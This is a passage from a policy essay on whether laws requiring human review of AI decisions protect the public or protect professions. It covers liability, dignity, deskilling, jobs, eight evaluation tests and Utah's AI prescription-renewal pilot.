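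In medicine, the two kinds of lawsuit now under way would produce very different evidence. Pennsylvania can win its licensing suit over the Character.AI chatbot without proving that any patient was harmed. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI over an injury. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that the pastor delayed care until suffering a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. To win damages, the pastor would normally have to show that the advice was wrong and caused the delay. OpenAI could respond with evidence about what the pastor would have done without the advice.

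## Which reasons for requiring a person do not depend on fewer errors?

The net-benefit formula includes errors, reviewers' time and people who go unserved. A mandate with a negative net benefit may still be worth having if it gives injured people someone to hold responsible, treats people with respect, preserves a skill or saves jobs. Each of these aims needs its own evidence, because a mandate can fail to achieve them too.

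### Someone to hold responsible

Unlike software, a professional who signs a decision can lose a license or be questioned under oath, and so has a motive to take care. An injured person can also see from the signature whom to complain about, which can be hard to work out when several companies had a part in the decision.

The person who signs may take the blame without having had control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology at the expense of the person operating it.

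One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane amid a confusing series of alarms. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for a flight. The certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over, so on paper only the pilots could have failed.

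In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's own emergency braking was off while the software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company.

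Elish was writing about public blame, not legal liability, and the operators in both cases did make mistakes. One pilot pulled the nose up when the plane needed to go down, and the Uber driver was looking away from the road. But Elish also describes a case in which the operator escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered no dose. The technician could not have known, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Blame seems to fall on people who had some apparent chance to step in, and a review mandate gives the reviewer that chance, at least on paper. If a doctor signs hundreds of AI decisions a day, the company that set the pace can use the signature to shift blame to the doctor.

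One response is to protect the reviewer. In August 2026, Khan described a California bill, AB 2575, that would shield health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. That seems fair to the workers. But a legislature that requires their review and also shields them from liability can't defend the review as a source of accountability. It has to make someone else liable, presumably the hospital or the developer, and it could do that without requiring the review.

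A mandate serves accountability if injured people get an explanation or compensation more often than they would without it. Court and disciplinary records could show whether they do, and who paid. If reviewers' insurers mostly pay for errors that began in the software, the mandate has shifted the cost away from the software company, which is best able to fix them. Making that company liable and requiring it to carry insurance would probably help patients more. The case for a reviewer is stronger where the company is abroad or bankrupt, or where nobody can prove what went wrong inside the software.

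### Dignity and the right to contest a decision

Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects the rule to human dignity because it protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision".

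On this view, a person deserves to be heard by someone who can understand their situation, even if the machine would have decided correctly. But many reviewers don't provide such a hearing. Human review by Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim was hardly respectful to patients. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, so it has the same weakness as the other laws that use that word.

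Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested whether people care who decides for reasons other than wanting fewer mistakes. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, they had 1,919 US job seekers choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. They randomly varied the systems' features to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that an applicant would choose a system.

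| Feature | Increase in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests, a person decides (instead of AI alone) | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants, a person decides among those who pass (instead of AI alone) | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A person reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicant can choose a human evaluation at the start | 12.9 |
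| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Putting a person in charge mattered about as much to applicants as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. Applicants valued the right to a review about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted review only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people may value fair procedure for its own sake, but acknowledge that applicants may also have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many errors.

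The second row of the table is harder to reconcile with dignity. When AI screens first, nobody reads the applications it rejects, so the rejected applicants get no human consideration. Applicants still valued this arrangement almost as much as one in which a person sees every application. They may not have noticed the difference, or may have imagined themselves passing the screen. Either way, a company could win much of the approval that comes from having a human decide, even though no person considers the applicants its AI rejects. Stated preferences are therefore weak evidence that a mandate treats people with respect.

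The survey also suggests that review on request could satisfy many people. If the effects simply add up, an AI that decides alone but offers both a human evaluation at the start and a review after a rejection gains about 27 points. That figure allows for the review adding slightly less when no person is otherwise involved. Having a person decide every case gains about 29. But the choices were hypothetical, and the appeals in them took no time or effort. Wang and colleagues also cite two studies of loan applicants. In one, the right to contest a decision made the process seem fairer, but adding a human supervisor didn't. In the other, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it.

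Britain has moved toward human review on request. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Since February 5, 2026, companies may automate most significant decisions, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

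The European Commission proposed a similar change to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a company could call automation "necessary" even where a person could have made the same decision, and that human intervention might become a formality. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October, but White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position.

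Review on request is far cheaper because most people don't ask for it, which is also its main weakness. Michigan's agency later re-examined automatic fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed most of them. A right to contest does little for someone who doesn't know about the decision, doesn't understand it or doesn't have time to challenge it.

Review on request is probably good enough where the person learns of the decision promptly, can challenge it in a few minutes and loses little by waiting. A rejected job applicant who gets a clear notice might qualify. Someone whose benefits stop at once probably doesn't, and it may be better to review every such decision before it takes effect. To check whether review on request is working, a regulator could have people re-examine a random sample of the decisions nobody contested. If they would reverse as large a share of those as of the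 contested ones, the people who most need the right to a review aren't using it.

### Keeping human skill

Hospitals need people who can tell when the software has gone wrong and can work when it fails, and those skills fade without use. Two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had done most of their flying in aircraft they mainly monitored, and Elish notes that lost skill is one explanation for why they failed to recover from a fairly simple stall.

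The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced AI. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a margin of error for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study did not assign patients at random, so the doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the later months.

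*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill this way. In a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, and their unaided detection of polyps did not change significantly after a period of using AI. Inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with its help, and 36.3% after the help stopped. The last figure is too close to the first to show that they had learned anything lasting. The trial included only six experienced doctors, so it could have missed a modest loss of skill among them.

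Even if the Polish result is right, it is an awkward argument for a review mandate. The doctors carried out every colonoscopy themselves, so if AI weakened their skill, it did so while they were doing what such a mandate requires. The pilots of Flight 447 were also in the cockpit because the law required it. People keep a skill by doing the work unaided, and experts quoted by the news site The Decoder recommended regular practice without AI, along with training and performance monitoring.

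Doctors who do some procedures without AI to keep their skills may miss growths that the AI would have helped them find. Suppose that doctors perform 100,000 colonoscopies a year, that AI raises detection by four percentage points, and that losing their skill would lower unaided detection by six points. If the AI is unavailable for 1% of procedures, lost skill means about 60 more patients with a missed growth each year. If doctors instead do a tenth of all procedures without AI to stay in practice, about 400 more patients have a growth missed. On these invented figures, practicing on patients prevents more missed growths than it causes only if the AI is unavailable for more than about 7% of procedures. Simulators or old recordings might preserve skill with much less harm to patients. But the calculation leaves out an important benefit of practice, since skilled doctors may also catch more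 of the AI's mistakes when it is working.

A state that wants to show that a mandate preserves skill would need to test reviewers regularly without the AI and compare them with people the mandate doesn't cover. It should also record how often the software is unavailable. It may find that it needs a few hundred people who stay in practice rather than a reviewer on every case.

### Saving jobs

Unions openly argue for protecting jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that they are seeking contract language to prevent mass layoffs. Anne Lofaso, a law professor, expects them to ask for "work preservation" clauses, which typically make employers retrain workers or keep skilled staff. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, pointed out that only about 10% of US workers have a union, so union contracts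 can't protect the rest. Khan describes campaigns for laws that would forbid employers to replace teachers, court reporters, nurses and others with AI.

Protecting jobs is a serious argument for a law requiring a person. Automation may save each customer a few dollars while a small number of workers lose their livelihoods, and some of them will never find a job as good. Such a law can slow the change and give workers something to bargain with.

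Economists usually reply that helping the workers directly would cost everyone else less. Suppose a law keeps 100 reviewers in jobs paying $60,000 a year, and their review achieves nothing else. Customers pay $6 million a year for it. If the reviewers could earn $45,000 elsewhere, the law is worth only $1.5 million a year to them. The government could pay them that amount instead, and even if each dollar of tax cost the economy an extra 30 cents, the total cost would be under $2 million a year. The payments could also stop when those workers retired, while a mandate would require companies to keep hiring new reviewers.

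The reply is much weaker if the reviewers would find no other work. The law would then be worth up to $6 million to them, and paying them that much from taxes would cost $7.8 million. So the reply depends heavily on what displaced workers go on to earn and on whether they ever receive the direct support, which they have reason to doubt if no legislature has funded it. The argument for a mandate is weakest for physicians, who would seldom have trouble finding other patients.

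A mandate meant to save jobs should be judged by how many jobs it saves and what each one costs. If only license holders can satisfy the mandate, it might raise their pay without employing many more people, because licensing raised wages but cut employment in the study by Kleiner and Soltas.

No calculation can settle whether keeping a job is worth $20,000 or $60,000 a year of other people's money. Voters may reasonably want to keep cashiers in their grocery stores, just as they may want to support small farms. A law passed for that reason is protectionist, because its main effect is to preserve existing jobs, but it can still be a legitimate choice. The people paying for it can ask what it costs, compare it with other ways of helping those workers, and vote out the legislators who chose it.

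Presenting the same law as a safety measure keeps people from asking those questions. One sponsor of Rhode Island's checkout law cited jobs, so shoppers there can ask how much they pay for each cashier the law keeps employed. If the sponsors had spoken only of safety, nobody would have had a reason to work that out, and opponents would have seemed to be arguing against protecting the elderly. Evidence that reviewers catch few errors might then lead to demands for more reviewers. The cost would also be harder to see, because a program to support workers appears in the state budget, while a mandate's cost is spread across insurance premiums, legal fees and grocery bills.

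## Which tests separate a protective mandate from a protectionist one?

Sponsors of both protective and protectionist mandates cite safety, so a mandate's stated purpose doesn't show which kind it is. Governments faced the same problem with occupational licenses and wrote formal procedures for judging them. Those procedures and the studies of nurses, lawyers and AI reviewers suggest eight tests. Three measure outcomes, three start from the text of a bill, and two concern how officials enforce and revise the rule.

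### How governments already judge such rules

Twenty-two US states have laws that provide for a "sunrise review" when someone proposes a new occupational license. A government office or a committee of legislators examines whether the unlicensed work harms people, what a license would cost and often whether a milder rule would do, and then advises the legislature. *Too Many Licenses* (Sanchez, Smith Pohl and Knepper, 2022) collected 494 of these reviews from 15 states, dating from 1985 to 2017. Its publisher, the Institute for Justice, represents people who challenge licensing laws. Reviewers recommended a license only about 20% of the time. Legislatures enacted 73% of the licenses that reviewers had endorsed, taking about two years on average, and 36% of those they had advised against, taking about eight.

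The reviews may have changed legislators' minds, or legislators may have seen for themselves which proposals were weak. Sanchez and colleagues did not compare these states with states that have no sunrise reviews, so their figures can't show which. The quality of the reviews also varied. Colorado gives a six-person office at least ten months for each report, and the office recommended a license in 8% of reviews. In Arizona, legislators heard from interested parties at a meeting or two, seldom did any research, and recommended a license in 61%. Careful reviewing probably explains much of the difference. But Colorado's office is also skeptical of regulation, and a low approval rate doesn't prove that it judged correctly.

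The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/958* (2018) obliges member states to assess any new restriction on a profession before adopting it. The government has the burden of proof. It must consider less restrictive means, and it can't rely on purely economic grounds. A rule that let only one profession approve AI decisions would probably count, because the directive covers tasks that a law reserves for people with a specific qualification. (The ban on economic grounds may leave some room for saving jobs, since the directive accepts the protection of workers and social policy as legitimate aims.)

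The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) says that the Commission took action against 23 member states for failing to write the directive properly into national law. Many had left out rules made by parliaments or professional bodies, and most had not ensured that the assessments would be independent. Of the 24 states that answered a survey, 12 could name a specific rule that the assessment had blocked, changed or deterred. The Commission could not check those answers and found that the assessments often lacked supporting evidence or data.

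Banks explains in *Competition and the Public Interest* that under Australia's National Competition Policy of the 1990s, a government could keep or introduce a restriction on competition only if it could show that the benefits to the community exceeded the costs. Australian Competition Law's *Competition Policy Review*, which discusses a 2015 review of the policy, gives a second condition, that the aim can be achieved only by restricting competition. Governments had to re-examine their restrictions at least once every ten years, according to APEC (2003).

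*Competition Policy for the Modern Economy*, an Australian Treasury paper (Barker, 2025), credits the success of the country's competition policy to payments to the states and independent checks on whether they had kept their promises. Commitment waned once the payments stopped, and treasurers did not agree to revive the policy until November 2024.

The policy was hard to apply to professions even in its good years. Keddie (2005) describes the first national review of a profession under the policy, in which the government's Productivity Commission found too little public benefit to justify regulating architects. The architects had managed to replace the separate state reviews with a national one, which delayed reform. The test also gave governments a lot of discretion because they could weigh factors such as social welfare and equity. A committee of the Australian Parliament received many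 complaints about how governments applied the test.

The US Federal Trade Commission can only advise states on their licensing laws. Its staff published a paper on advanced practice nurses in 2014 and later used it to comment on a West Virginia bill that would have put some of these nurses under the state's medical boards. They urged the legislature to avoid restrictions that were not "narrowly tailored to address well-founded patient safety concerns". Based on that advice, a legislator could ask whether the danger is real and whether the rule fits it. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2014), whose members can lose work to nurse anesthetists, objected to the agency's involvement in state rules.

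All four procedures deal mainly with who may do a job. None requires anyone to find out whether human reviewers catch errors.

### Eight tests

| Test | Evidence needed | Suggests protection | Suggests protectionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm: do people come to more harm without the review? | Injuries and errors with the review and with whatever people would use otherwise | More harm without it | No difference, or less harm without it |
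| 2. Correction: do reviewers correct more than they spoil? | The AI's answer, the reviewer's answer and the right answer for the same cases | Corrections clearly outweigh spoiled decisions | Reviewers change almost nothing, or spoil as much as they correct |
| 3. Price: do prices, delays and incumbents' earnings rise while outcomes stay flat? | Trends in places with and without the mandate | Outcomes improve too | Costs and earnings rise and outcomes don't improve |
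| 4. Reviewer: may anyone of proven competence do the review? | The bill, and tests of other people's competence | Several routes to qualify | One profession only, though others do as well |
| 5. Task: does the duty follow the risk of the task? | The bill, and the harm each task can do | It covers the riskiest tasks, whoever does them | It covers whatever one occupation does |
| 6. Equal standard: do unaided people face the same standard? | The bill, and unaided people's error rates | Comparable checks on both | Checks on the machine only, though people err as often |
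| 7. Complaints: who complains, and about what? | Complaint records | Users, about injuries | Competitors, about prices |
| 8. Revision: does the duty change when the evidence does? | Review clauses and later amendments | It loosens or tightens with the evidence | It stays or grows whatever the evidence |

The harm, reviewer, task and revision tests are adapted from questions in the official procedures. Part of the price test is also official, since most sunrise laws provide for weighing costs to consumers, but its comparison with incumbents' earnings comes from economists' studies of licensing. The correction, equal-standard and complaints tests are inferences from the evidence on AI reviewers, nonlawyers and licensing boards.

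### Measuring what the review does

The harm test needs a realistic comparison, often with places that don't have the rule. Early midwife licensing passed this test because fewer mothers died in the states that adopted it. Physician supervision of trained nurse midwives failed because it made no measurable difference to babies' health. Patient outcomes in a neighboring state without the rule count as evidence, but that state's decision to do without it doesn't by itself. The European Union's directive makes a similar point about member states.

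A good safety record may result from the safeguard itself. Georgia's sunrise reviewers knew of no complaints against surgical assistants, and Colorado's found no evidence of harm, so both saw little need for a license. That was reasonable, but the assistants worked under the direct supervision of surgeons, so their record couldn't show how they would do alone. An AI company that cites a clean record has the same problem if doctors were checking its software's decisions.

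A small number of cases without serious injury is weak evidence that an AI is safe, even if no human reviewed its decisions. Suppose an AI renews 3,000 prescriptions on its own and nobody is seriously hurt. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 serious injuries a year if the AI handled a million renewals.

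Conversable Economist observes that the case for regulating an occupation is often simple, because something bad happened to someone and a rule might have prevented it, while the costs of the rule are harder to see. Colorado's reviewers guard against regulating too readily by looking for complaints specific and serious enough to merit disciplinary action.

If AI has never done a task without human review, there is no record to examine, and the answer depends on who has to prove what. Six of the 15 states that Sanchez and colleagues studied ask for evidence of past harm, which can't exist yet for a new technology, so someone proposing a mandate would struggle to justify it in those states. A European government doesn't have to produce a study as long as its analysis demonstrates a genuine risk, so a mandate is easier to defend there.

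Proof of harm isn't enough to justify a mandate, because the mandate may not prevent the harm. Dialysis patients are among the few consumers who have campaigned for licensing, in their case of the technicians who run the dialysis machines. According to Sanchez and colleagues, Colorado's reviewers found that complaints generally concerned infection control and quality of care, which they judged not directly related to the technicians' skills or training. That is surprising, since infection control presumably depends a good deal on training. The reviewers saw no evidence that a license would reduce the risk. Reviewers in four of the five states that studied the question thought a license unwarranted, but four states eventually required one.

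The correction test applies the same question to a reviewer. It needs cases for which someone has recorded the AI's answer, the reviewer's answer and the right one. The rate at which reviewers overrule the AI is not a substitute for these records. If reviewers change 300 of 10,000 decisions, the override rate is 3% whether they corrected 250 errors and spoiled 50 good decisions or corrected 50 errors and spoiled 250 good decisions.

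Even good data can mislead. The answer treated as correct often comes from a panel of the reviewers' own profession, whose members may share the reviewers' habits. Reviewers who suspect planted errors will probably look harder than usual. Software companies may also behave differently because of the reviewer, and a count of corrections doesn't measure this. A company might test its product more carefully because a doctor will see the mistakes, or less carefully because the doctor is supposed to catch them. Any result also goes out of date as the AI improves.

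Under the price test, a mandate looks protectionist if it raises prices without improving outcomes. Kleiner describes two studies that found this pattern. Tougher licensing exams for dentists raised the price of basic dental work without improving patients' dental health, and stricter licensing of mortgage brokers raised the price of mortgages without affecting foreclosures. The dental result is more convincing because dentists treat teeth directly. Foreclosures depend heavily on lost jobs and falling house prices, so brokers could have improved without a noticeable change in the foreclosure rate.

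Prices can also rise because customers trust the service more and want more of it. The number of people served helps show why prices rose. If a mandate makes patients trust an AI clinic more, both its prices and its number of patients should rise. If the mandate mainly makes the service scarcer or more expensive to provide, prices rise and fewer people use it.

Comparing incumbents' earnings before and after a law can miss what they gain from it. A new license raises pay above its old level, but an AI mandate may only stop pay from falling. Suppose translators earn $50,000 when translation software arrives, and one state requires a human translator to approve every official document. Five years later, translators there still earn $50,000, while those in other states earn $40,000. A before-and-after study would find no effect, though the law is worth $10,000 a year to each translator. Steady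 earnings can also mislead because someone else may collect the gain, such as the companies that charge nurse practitioners to find them a supervisor.

### Reading the bill

Outcome data usually arrive years after the vote, if they arrive at all, whereas anyone can read the bill before it passes.

Georgia's 2016 law on lactation consultants, who help mothers breastfeed, clearly fails the reviewer test. It accepted only one of the existing certifications, and the association of people who held that certification had lobbied for the law. State reviewers had recommended against a license in 2013. More than 800 other consultants would have had to stop work, including Mary Jackson, an Institute for Justice client who had taught doctors and nurses. A lawsuit had put the law on hold when Sanchez and colleagues wrote.

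The European directive requires governments to consider, where relevant, whether people can qualify by other routes and why other professions can't share a reserved task. The equivalent for an AI mandate would be to accept as a reviewer anyone who can find the AI's mistakes in a set of test cases.

Some tasks do need reviewers from one profession. Few people other than surgeons can judge a plan for an operation, and a state can take away a surgeon's license for careless work. A bill that lets other people qualify by exam can still exclude them in practice if the exam costs as much as the license would. Even a bill that passes the reviewer test may produce worthless review, because an employer can pick the cheapest person the law allows and give that person a second or two per case.

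Restaurants are the clearest example of the task test. Bad cooking can make people very ill, but no US state licenses restaurant cooks. Most places inspect kitchens instead, because the danger comes from how a kitchen stores and handles food. Sunrise reviewers have suggested similar remedies for other occupations. In Georgia they proposed amending building codes instead of licensing utility contractors, and in Colorado they proposed requiring a bond from closing agents, who handle the last stage of a home sale.

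An AI mandate looks suspicious when it covers the same tasks as an occupation. A bill that requires a lawyer to approve every legal document treats an appeal against a parking ticket like an asylum claim. The European directive targets this kind of rule by requiring governments to treat comparable risks alike. But occupational boundaries, though crude, are well known, while sorting tasks by risk takes knowledge that legislators may lack. If companies do the sorting, they have an incentive to call their own products low-risk, and a profession that helps to write the list of "high-risk" tasks can make it match its own work.

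The equal-standard test compares what the law requires of a machine with what it requires of unaided people who do the same work. In the British test of wills, about one in five written by solicitors failed. If a legislator wants a solicitor to approve every AI-written will because AI makes mistakes, the same reasoning would also support checking the wills that solicitors write. By contrast, European breast-screening programs already have two radiologists read each mammogram, so requiring a radiologist to check an AI's reading extends an existing safeguard to the machine.

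Equal error rates don't always mean equal danger. Doctors who are each wrong 2% of the time mostly make different mistakes, and a second doctor would often notice them. Software with the same error rate repeats its mistakes in every clinic, and running it again wouldn't catch them. It also may not be subject to lawsuits or license loss. A stricter rule for software can be fair, but the rule's supporters should be able to say which difference justifies it. If they can't, the legislature could end the unequal treatment either by loosening that rule or by checking people more.

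### Complaints and revisions

The complaints about teeth whitening in North Carolina, which were mostly about low prices, point to protectionism. Complaint files are rarely that clear.

Who proposed the rule is a much weaker test. Among sunrise reports that identified who had asked for regulation, 83% named an industry group and 4% named consumers. Because industry groups are behind most proposals, their backing does little to distinguish good proposals from bad ones.

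Competitors may be the first to see real harm, as when a lawyer takes over a botched divorce, while defrauded immigrants may be afraid to complain at all. Users may also overestimate what a license means, as Colorado's reviewers thought dialysis patients often did. It is therefore useful to record what injury a complaint alleges and whether it happened. A rival's complaint deserves an investigation if it identifies an injured patient, but not if it concerns only price.

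Evidence about a mandate can change quickly because AI changes quickly. The European directive requires governments to monitor their rules after adopting them and to consider, where relevant, technical developments that widen or narrow the gap between what professionals and their customers know. AI could widen or narrow that gap. The European Commission found shortcomings in 11 member states' provisions for monitoring. Australia's ten-year cycle suits rules for architects better than rules for software whose error rate may halve in a year.

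Licensing campaigns show how a rule can advance despite the evidence against it. Colorado's private investigators asked for a license five times between 1985 and 2014 before the state agreed. A human-review mandate would be similarly suspicious if it survived, or spread to new tasks, after good studies had found no benefit.

A law may also stay the same because the evidence is unclear, or because legislatures seldom revisit laws. A new law has no revision history, so one can only check whether it provides for revision. Frequent revision isn't always a good sign either, since amendments can result from lobbying as easily as from data. If a duty lapses once a company reports a low error rate, the company has a strong incentive to underreport errors.

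### Putting the results together

Whether a mandate is protectionist depends on its effect, so the judgment should rest on outcome data when they exist, not on a tally of the tests. A mandate that demonstrably prevents deaths is protective even if it is badly designed. If reviewers catch nothing, even a well-designed mandate wastes money, but it is protectionist only if incumbents gain from it.

Conflicting outcome results can point to a remedy. Suppose reviewers correct far more AI decisions than they spoil, yet patients in states that require review do no better overall than patients elsewhere. One likely reason is that review costs so much, or takes so long, that some people go without care. The state could then require review in fewer cases or let lower-paid staff do it, without abolishing the requirement.

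Each requirement in a mandate should be assessed separately. The European Commission complains that governments often fail to do this when they introduce several requirements at once. A typical AI mandate requires that a person review the decision, that the person hold a certain license, and that the person review every case. Human review may save lives while requiring a physician to do it mainly protects physicians' income. This happened in the hypothetical prescription example once pharmacists could review almost as well for a third of the cost.

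Until outcome data exist, the design tests can change our estimate of how likely a mandate is to be protectionist. Suppose that half of all mandates are mainly protectionist, and that 80% of those name a single profession, compared with 40% of the rest. Finding that a bill names a single profession then raises the probability that it is protectionist from 50% to 67%, so one such bill in three still isn't. Finding that the duty also covers everything that profession does adds less evidence than it would on its own, because bills modeled on a licensing statute tend to have both features. Lobbying by incumbents is weak evidence. If they lobbied for 90% of the protectionist mandates and 80% of the others, learning that they did would raise the probability only from 50% to 53%.

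A legislature that must act on odds like these should consider which mistake it can undo. If an unreviewed error could kill someone, it makes sense to keep the reviewer until someone has measured the reviewer's effect. If the customer can get a refund, the legislature has much less to lose by waiting for evidence before requiring a reviewer.

### Suspecting the vendors too

Companies that sell AI can gain as much from ending review as professionals gain from keeping it. At $15 a review, a company that handles a million decisions a year would save $15 million. Its claim that reviewers are useless therefore needs the same scrutiny as a medical association's claim that they are vital.

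The harm test applies to vendors with little change. It should ask who chose the test cases, whether they included the hardest patients, and whether the company compared its software with a good doctor or a tired one. The correction test is harder to apply because the vendor often holds the only records of the AI's original output and the reviewer's changes. A vendor that publishes its override rate but not the outcomes has left out the part that matters. A proposal to end review for every task, including the riskiest, fails the task test just as a bill that reserves every task for lawyers does. It also matters whether the company would accept the liability that the reviewer now carries. A refusal would suggest that it is less sure of its software than it claims.

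A large vendor that already employs physicians can absorb the cost of human review more easily than a small rival can, so it may prefer a law that requires review, much as producers of dirty coal preferred a law that required scrubbers.

Both sides had money at stake in the recent dispute over Uber. Its drivers did almost the same work as taxi drivers but usually without a taxi license, which taxi companies and some officials said was unsafe. According to Kleiner, the price of an individual New York taxi medallion, the permit to operate a cab, fell by 23% between its 2013 peak and the beginning of 2015. Those losses gave the taxi companies a reason to complain but did not make the complaint false. Uber vetted its drivers and let passengers rate them, and many customers liked the service. But while passengers can judge a driver's manners and perhaps the driving, they can't see a criminal record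 or worn brakes. Crash and assault rates per trip for both kinds of driver would have been better evidence than either side's claims.

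## How do current AI mandates fare on these tests?

Since January 2026, physicians in Utah have been checking an AI's decisions to renew real prescriptions, and the state has published how often the physicians agreed with the AI. Those figures make it possible to partly apply the correction test, which needs records that few legislatures have when they pass a mandate. Mandates on insurance refusals, therapy, legal advice and vehicles are easier to judge by their text than by their outcomes, which would require appeal files, injury reports and crash counts. Some of those records exist, and they could reverse a judgment based on the text alone.

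### Prescription renewals in Utah

State and federal law technically don't let an AI program handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signaled that it didn't plan to intervene. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend a state rule for one company at a time, for a limited period, if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. Doctronic, a health technology company, got the first agreement for prescription renewals. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

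The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes Doctronic's plan. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies, lab tests and whether the medicine is working. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

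Physician oversight decreases in three phases. In the first, a physician licensed in Utah approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterward. In the third, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The original contract set the first phase at 250 patients and the second at 1,000. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later changed this so that each group of drugs leaves the first phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

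The change was sensible. The list of permitted drugs runs from vitamin C to apixaban, a blood thinner, and under the old rule 250 renewals of ordinary blood pressure pills could have released the blood thinner too. But 250 is still a small sample. Even if physicians found no dangerous error in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. Another 1,000 clean reviews would lower that limit to about 0.24%.

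Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase differently, with the company checking only 10% of cases. If so, 1,000 more patients would add only 100 reviews, and the true rate could still be nearly 0.9%.

### What the physicians found

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The table converts the percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare to numbers per 1,000 requests, but the actual sample was small.

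| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second thought renewal was fine | 43 |
| Neither physician was satisfied | 22 |
| **AI passed the case to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician agreed that it should have | 193 |
| Physician thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The physicians therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals on first review, and with 97% after a second physician's review. The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, another 59 would have been in dispute.

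State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, offers a better benchmark, which is that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That suggests the AI decides much as another physician would. It doesn't show who was right, which the correction test requires. The nearest substitute is the state's risk rating of the disagreements. After about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, none of the reported cases rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". (Doctronic supplied the analyses.)

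Whether such corrections justify the review depends on what they are worth. If each review costs $15, as in the earlier prescription example, reviewing 720 recommended renewals costs $10,800, or about $490 for each of the 22 objections that a second physician shared. An objection about an overdue lab test for someone on a blood thinner could easily be worth that, but an objection to renewing vitamin C could not. The first physician may also have been right in some of the 43 cases where the second overruled the objection, which would lower the cost per useful objection.

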